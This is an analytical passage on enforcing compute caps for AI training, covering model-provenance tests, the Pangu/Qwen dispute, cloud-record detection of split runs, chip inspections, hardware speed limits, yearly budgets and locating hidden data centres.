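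When a transcript is missing or an auditor doubts it, the model's weights may show where the model came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from separate random weights.

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models are related by comparing the order of their units. A layer contains many interchangeable units, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. The random starting weights therefore determine which unit ends up in which position, and further training alters the units but normally leaves them in place. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Most units match the one in the same position if the models are related, while the matches are in random order if they are not.

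The p-value, calculated from the matches, is the probability that two unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance. An auditor can set the rate of false accusations by choosing a cut-off for it. With a cut-off of one in a million, the test would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a million, provided that training treated all the units alike, as it usually does.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, which make 210 pairs. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's training data. The tests still detected its link to Llama 2 after this large second stage of training.

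This version of the test fails if someone has rearranged the units or changed the model's design. Zhu and colleagues developed another version that first matches units by comparing how they respond to the same inputs. It gave values near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its false-positive rate is less certain than the first version's, because the results behaved like true p-values on 141 unrelated pairs but have no mathematical guarantee of always doing so.

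*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a quicker way to search a large collection. It summarises each weight matrix by the shape of its spectrum, a set of numbers that describes how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rearranging the units or multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change this shape. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, which AllenAI made from it, had nearly identical spectra, while Llama 2's was clearly different. The method identifies a model's origin by finding the known base model whose spectra have the most similar shape, and was tested on collections of up to 499 models. However, it always returns a closest match, even if the true parent is missing from the collection. An auditor should therefore use it to find candidates, then check them with a test that has a known error rate.

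Sometimes an auditor can only send requests to a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that an auditor can still use to check whether the model derives from another, based on the order of the original model's training data. The tests require either a large amount of text from the suspected model or the training of several additional models. The original developer must also disclose at least part of its data order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, but a compute account would already contain this information.

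None of these tests can verify a balance. Suppose the example model's developer declared a starting checkpoint with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP but used a later one from the same run, with 5 × 10^23. The finished model would be related to both checkpoints, so Zhu and colleagues' test would be positive either way. The test would also link two models that different companies had built separately from the same base. It is designed to treat a student model as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights, so it cannot help enforce a rule on distillation.

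### The Pangu dispute

A disagreement in July 2025 shows why error rates matter. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab publicly denied this, saying it had developed and trained the model independently.

Under a cumulative cap, Pangu's compute total would depend on whether it was built from Qwen2.5-14B, as Huawei's accusers claim. Pangu uses 16 billion parameters per token, and Huawei says it trained on 13 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2.5-14B has 14.7 billion parameters and, according to Alibaba, trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Pangu's total would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if Huawei is right, and about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if its accusers are, because Qwen's training compute would be added.

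Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, producing a sequence of one number per layer for each of four types of matrix. They then calculated the correlation between different models' sequences, where 1 is a perfect match in how they rise and fall. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

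As further evidence, they reported that the two models had similar patterns in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The method also gave strong similarities for known descendants. One of these was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by converting an ordinary Qwen model, the same kind of conversion they accused Huawei of.

This is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. Scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the accusation partly depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.927. Twelve models are too few to establish how often unrelated models score this high. The sequences are also short, covering a few dozen layers each, and similar designs or training methods could produce similar trends from the first layer to the last. Yoon and colleagues call a coincidence extremely unlikely, but they do not calculate a false-positive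 rate from a large set of models known to be unrelated.

A unit-matching test would be more persuasive than correlations between layers, and a training transcript would be better still. If Huawei had fixed a seed in advance and kept its early checkpoints, an auditor could reproduce the random starting weights and re-run the first segments of training.

### Finding runs that are missing from the account

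An honest transcript for one run doesn't show that there were no others. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider how cloud companies could help regulators find large workloads that a developer has divided to stay below a legal threshold. The proposal rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
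- They can record the main features of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- They verify their customers' identities.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish a new frontier model within about 18 months.

Cloud companies monitor customers' chip reservations, energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering or leaving the data center. Some also collect more detailed measurements of how busy the chips are.

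The method first sorts jobs by their total operations, their speed, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds is classed as training, and a job that exceeds only some of them is classed as possible training. It then adds up a customer's consecutive suspected training jobs, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

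Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch divided workloads, except for simultaneous jobs that train almost independently and exchange very little data. They support this with reasoning but have not tested the method on real cloud records, so there are no measured rates of missed cases or false alarms. They accept frequent false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, arguing that few companies can afford frontier training.

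That reasoning fits their example threshold of 10^26 FLOP better than the illustrative limit of 10^24. For the 10^26 threshold, they suggest examining every job above 10^24. Under the 10^24 limit, the same ratio would mean examining every job above 10^22, and far more companies run jobs of that size.

The speed threshold causes a similar problem. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. To prevent anyone below it from performing 10^24 FLOP in three years, the threshold would have to be about 10^16 FLOP/s, the full speed of 11 H100s, which almost every serious customer would exceed.

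Some regard a three-year delay as a success because the rest of the industry would have moved on by then. But a long pause is meant to keep the industry from moving on, so a regulator enforcing a cumulative cap would have to keep adding up the compute from a model's training jobs for as long as the model existed.

The method also adds up jobs by customer, while a cumulative cap applies to each model. Two unrelated models from one company would raise a false alarm. If one company trained a checkpoint and another continued training it, the method might never add their jobs together. An inspector can use the cloud records to decide where to look, but then needs the accounts and transcripts to establish which model each job was for.

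Employees may notice what the cloud records miss. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at both AI developers and cloud companies, and point out that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Someone who worked on an undeclared run could also identify the checkpoint it started from, which is hard to learn from a bill or a power meter.

### Monitoring what the chips do

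Another approach is to collect evidence from the chips themselves. Shavit proposes that the chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random times, together with fingerprints that the developer cannot alter. The developer must produce a matching transcript for every snapshot an inspector finds. If it can't, the inspector has found an undeclared run.

Inspectors would check a random sample of chips. Shavit calculates how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run of a given size, assuming H100s that each save a snapshot about every ten days. For 10^24 FLOP and ten million chips, his formula gives about 760,000 inspections a year. That number would be much less effective against smaller omissions:

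| Compute of the undeclared training (FLOP) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2% |
| 10^23 | 21% |
| 10^24 | 90% |

Splitting 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training into ten runs would barely reduce the chance of detection, because a snapshot from any of them would lack a transcript. This helps enforce a cumulative cap. But developers would have to keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, and a single undeclared run of 10^22 FLOP would usually go undetected.

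Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so ten million chips would require about 760 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of chips has since grown, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would require about 1,500 inspectors. That would be a large agency, but it would cost little compared with what companies spend on the chips.

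The technology for auditing compute is less developed than the arithmetic. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that chips have no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for such a system was not yet available, and that a comprehensive version would need cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

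More recent proposals combine several methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification built into the chips, four include some form of proof of training, and three, among them the MIRI draft treaty, include re-running declared workloads. Other measures include tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure a chip's power use and network traffic from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether outside instruments can cover every chip that lacks its own security features.

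They nevertheless expect a full set of these measures to prevent violations in monitored facilities, because the operator can cut the power as a last resort. That last resort is better suited to a ban on all training than to a compute cap, which allows training up to a limit. Under a cap, inspectors have to distinguish lawful runs from unlawful ones while the power is on.

### Models with no reliable history

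Transcripts work best when the developer prepares for them before training. For legacy models, it is too late to calculate a seed from the data and use it to set the starting weights. Many developers will also have deleted intermediate checkpoints, lost track of the exact data order, or replaced the chips they used.

Some older models could still pass part of an audit. EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia, published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, which let Choi and colleagues test its models. An auditor could re-run segments of such a model's training and confirm that the recorded data leads from each checkpoint to the next. Without a seed fixed in advance, the auditor would be less sure that the developer had not constructed the record to fit the weights. If only a model's final weights are available, an auditor could use the tests described above to look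 for related models, but would learn nothing directly about the compute used.

A developer could also train a model in secret after a pause begins and claim that it predates the pause, so that its compute would not count as new training. A government could prevent this by requiring developers to register, on the first day of the pause, a fingerprint of every checkpoint they want to keep. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the models. Any weights that were neither registered nor publicly available by that date would count as new and need a complete account.

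Registration makes a fixed allowance for further training much easier to audit, because auditors can check all training after registration against transcripts. It does not help when the developer of a legacy model claims that the model is well below the limit. If the developer declares a starting balance of 2 × 10^23 FLOP but the true figure is 8 × 10^23, it can add another 8 × 10^23 and finish with a model trained on 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Without a transcript of the earlier training, the auditor would have to judge the claim from old invoices and benchmark scores, and estimates from either could be off by a factor of two or more.

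## Limiting hardware or total budgets instead

Officials who cannot reconstruct a model's history may still be able to count the chips that could have trained it. Chips can perform only so many operations in a given time:

compute ≤ speed × time

If a law limits computing speed, it also limits how much training anyone can do in a year, and nobody has to decide where a run ends or which checkpoint it started from. A yearly compute budget for each developer has a similar effect, though a developer with enough chips could use the whole budget in a few days.

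### Sixteen chips for two years

Outside monitored facilities, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits a group of chips to the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. To calculate what such a group could do, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which gives the same speed as an H100's full 16-bit rating:

Speed: 16 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

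Time for 10^22 FLOP: 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

Time for 10^24 FLOP: 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Splitting the training into small runs doesn't make it faster. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP need no approval under the draft, but on 16 chips they would still take two years, or five years with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. MIRI describes 730 days as "unprecedentedly long" for a training run and thinks someone might detect it.

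The limit doesn't help inside monitored facilities, where 1,000 H100s could finish the same hundred runs in 12 days, so inspectors there have to rely on a training cap.

Someone outside could also try to join several small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, working together at full efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. It also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes and forbids owners from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Carrying a checkpoint from one site to the next would gain nothing, because only one cluster would be working at a time.

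Training across distant sites is hard, but that difficulty is less reassuring when the cap is low. According to the essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. If we take Grok-3 as the frontier model, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, then 0.1% is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the illustrative limit.

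A small cluster also keeps accumulating compute. Sixteen H100s at the assumed speed perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so in a ten-year pause they could train one model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues note that if better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the size at which clusters need monitoring must fall just as quickly. A threshold of 16 H100s would be below one H100 after three years. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as hardware.

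### Proposed limits on computing speed

Koopmanschap and Barten list two much higher limits on computing speed: 10^20 FLOP/s, from Aguirre, and 10^19 FLOP/s, from *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. If these limits applied to training, and the chips ran at the limit without interruption, they would allow the following:

| Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
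|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 × 10^16 | 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

Both proposals cap total compute at 10^27 FLOP, and a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would considerably delay a run of that size. The same speed limit would make hardly any difference under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a developer could reach that cap in just over a day.

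Aguirre's speed limit does not apply to training. It restricts how quickly a finished system may compute its outputs, so a developer could train the system on a faster cluster without breaking the limit. For clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, he proposes requiring the chips to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, whether they are training a model or running one. Koopmanschap and Barten list Miotti's figure only as a processing speed, so it is unclear whether the figure covers training.

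In an appendix to his essay, Aguirre defines a network's training compute to include data preparation, earlier training, and the training of any larger model it was distilled from. His limit on total compute is therefore cumulative, which his example for the United States left unclear. He applies the same limit to each output, counting every network that contributed to it. A company that ran ten specialist models as an ensemble would have to add up their compute, which an ordinary cumulative cap would not require.

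A government could also slow training by restricting the connections between chips. An online post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, lists two methods that governments could securely put in place with a year's preparation. They could remove the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, or limit the traffic to 100 kilobits per second. Developers could still use the chips to run models that fit on a single rack.

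They could also train on a single rack. An isolated rack with the computing power of 72 H100s, running at their full 16-bit speed, would take about 445 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but only 162 days to perform 10^24. Cutting the cables would therefore do much more to enforce a high cap than a low one.

### A yearly budget for each developer

Suppose the law allows each developer 10^24 FLOP of training a year, to divide among its models as it likes. Spread evenly over the year, this is 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is the output of 32 H100s running at full speed. A developer with 1,000 H100s could use the whole budget in 12 days and would then have to stop training until the next year.

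Under a budget, officials don't need to decide which computation counts toward which model. In the earlier example of a base model and ten specialists, the eleven runs use 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three and a half times the annual budget, whether the developer merges the specialists, combines them in a mixture of experts, or discards nine of them. Starting again from random weights doesn't avoid the limit either, because the new run counts toward the same budget.

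Aguirre describes chips that could enforce such a budget. Each chip could hold a licence for a fixed amount of training or running AI models, measured in FLOP, time or tokens, and stop when it had used that amount. A regulator could then divide a yearly budget of 10^24 FLOP into a hundred licences of 10^22 FLOP each. He also wants the operators of large clusters to report all the computation they perform, which would give officials a total to compare with the licences.

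That total would include much more than training. Suppose a company runs a model with 100 billion active parameters and produces a trillion tokens a day for its customers. At two operations per parameter per token, this would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and exhaust the budget in five days. The law would have to exempt ordinary use of models, so inspectors would still need to distinguish running a model from training one. They would also have to decide how to treat outputs that the company later used as training data.

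Like the one-year total considered earlier, a budget restricts harmless work but lets a single model grow year after year. A company that trains 50 small translation models with 3 × 10^22 FLOP each would exceed the budget, even though each model is far below the cap.

Developers could also get around a cap on total budgets by splitting into several companies. If five companies trained the same checkpoint in turn, each using its full budget, they could reach 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a couple of months. A regulator could treat companies under common ownership as one developer, but the law would still have to trace the model's lineage to cover a company that downloaded an unrelated developer's open model.

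Giving every developer the same budget would be simple but rather arbitrary, since a university laboratory would receive as much as a company with thousands of researchers. Basing budgets on past use would protect the largest companies from competition and reward them for training heavily before the pause.

A government could instead limit the total supply of chips. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's Executive Council cap yearly chip production, mainly to stop any country from building up enough capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty. But if the world's existing 20.2 million frontier AI chips averaged the speed of an H100 at 40% utilisation, they could already perform 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, enough to train 250,000 models to the illustrative limit.

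*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* makes a similar objection to banning new data centres in the United States. Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argue that developers could still build dangerous systems in existing data centres or in other countries. They are clearly right about existing data centres if the cap is as low as 10^24.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

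All of these rules depend on officials knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the operators make no effort to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings:

| Size of site (H100s) | Visible signs | Compute in a year at 40% utilisation (FLOP) | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
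|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | 1.2 × 10^25 | 29 days |
| 100 | None that stand out; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10 months |

The estimate is based on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they think an operator who actively concealed a site might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

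Even on the more favourable estimate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be hard to enforce against secret training. A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, could train a model up to the limit every month, or put a year's computation into one model and exceed the limit twelvefold. A cumulative cap would be no harder to evade in secret than a per-run cap, because a hidden developer would not report its compute use under either.

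A higher cap would be easier to enforce because a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. MIRI recognises this trade-off but gives it little weight because it considers a high limit too dangerous. It also concedes that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and that large covert clusters would remain a problem.

Even so, a hardware limit makes hidden training easier to prosecute. If it is illegal to keep 1,000 chips outside a declared facility, an inspector who finds them doesn't need to prove what they computed. Officials can also search for chips without searching for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each.

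Hidden chips should be most dangerous at the start of a pause, because they will wear out and be hard to replace if officials track every new chip from the factory. Scher and colleagues put the normal working life of an AI chip at only a few years. A secret site with 1,000 chips could still do a great deal of training in that time, since it would need only a month to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### Combining the limits

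Each limit leaves gaps that another can partly close:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | One very large run | Repeated runs on the same model | A cumulative cap, or a budget if the pause is short |
| Cumulative cap | Splitting a run, or continuing a model already at the limit | Starting again with new models; using several models together | A budget for new models, and a limit on the total compute behind each output |
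| Hardware limit outside monitored sites | Fast training on small clusters, however the developer divides it | Large amounts of training inside monitored sites; slow accumulation outside | A training cap that applies everywhere |
| Yearly budget | Unlimited new models, parallel branches and experiments | Putting every year's budget into one model; passing a model between companies | A cumulative cap |

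The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a per-run cap with a hardware limit, so repeated small runs inside monitored facilities remain legal. Replacing the per-run cap with a cumulative one would close that gap, provided the record of compute used to train the model was accurate.

Adding a budget would slow down developers who repeatedly train new models from scratch. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a company under a cumulative cap could train about twelve new models to the limit each year and use what it learned from each one to improve the next. A budget of 10^24 FLOP would allow only one. Whether this is worth the harm to companies with many small models depends on how much developers learn from full-sized runs. They could still test many ideas on models a hundredth of the size.

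A drafter could exempt most small projects by leaving runs below 10^22 FLOP out of the budget. The 50 translation models, at 3 × 10^22 FLOP each, would still count, but thousands of smaller ones would not. The cumulative cap must not have the same exemption, or developers could again split their training into runs too small to count.
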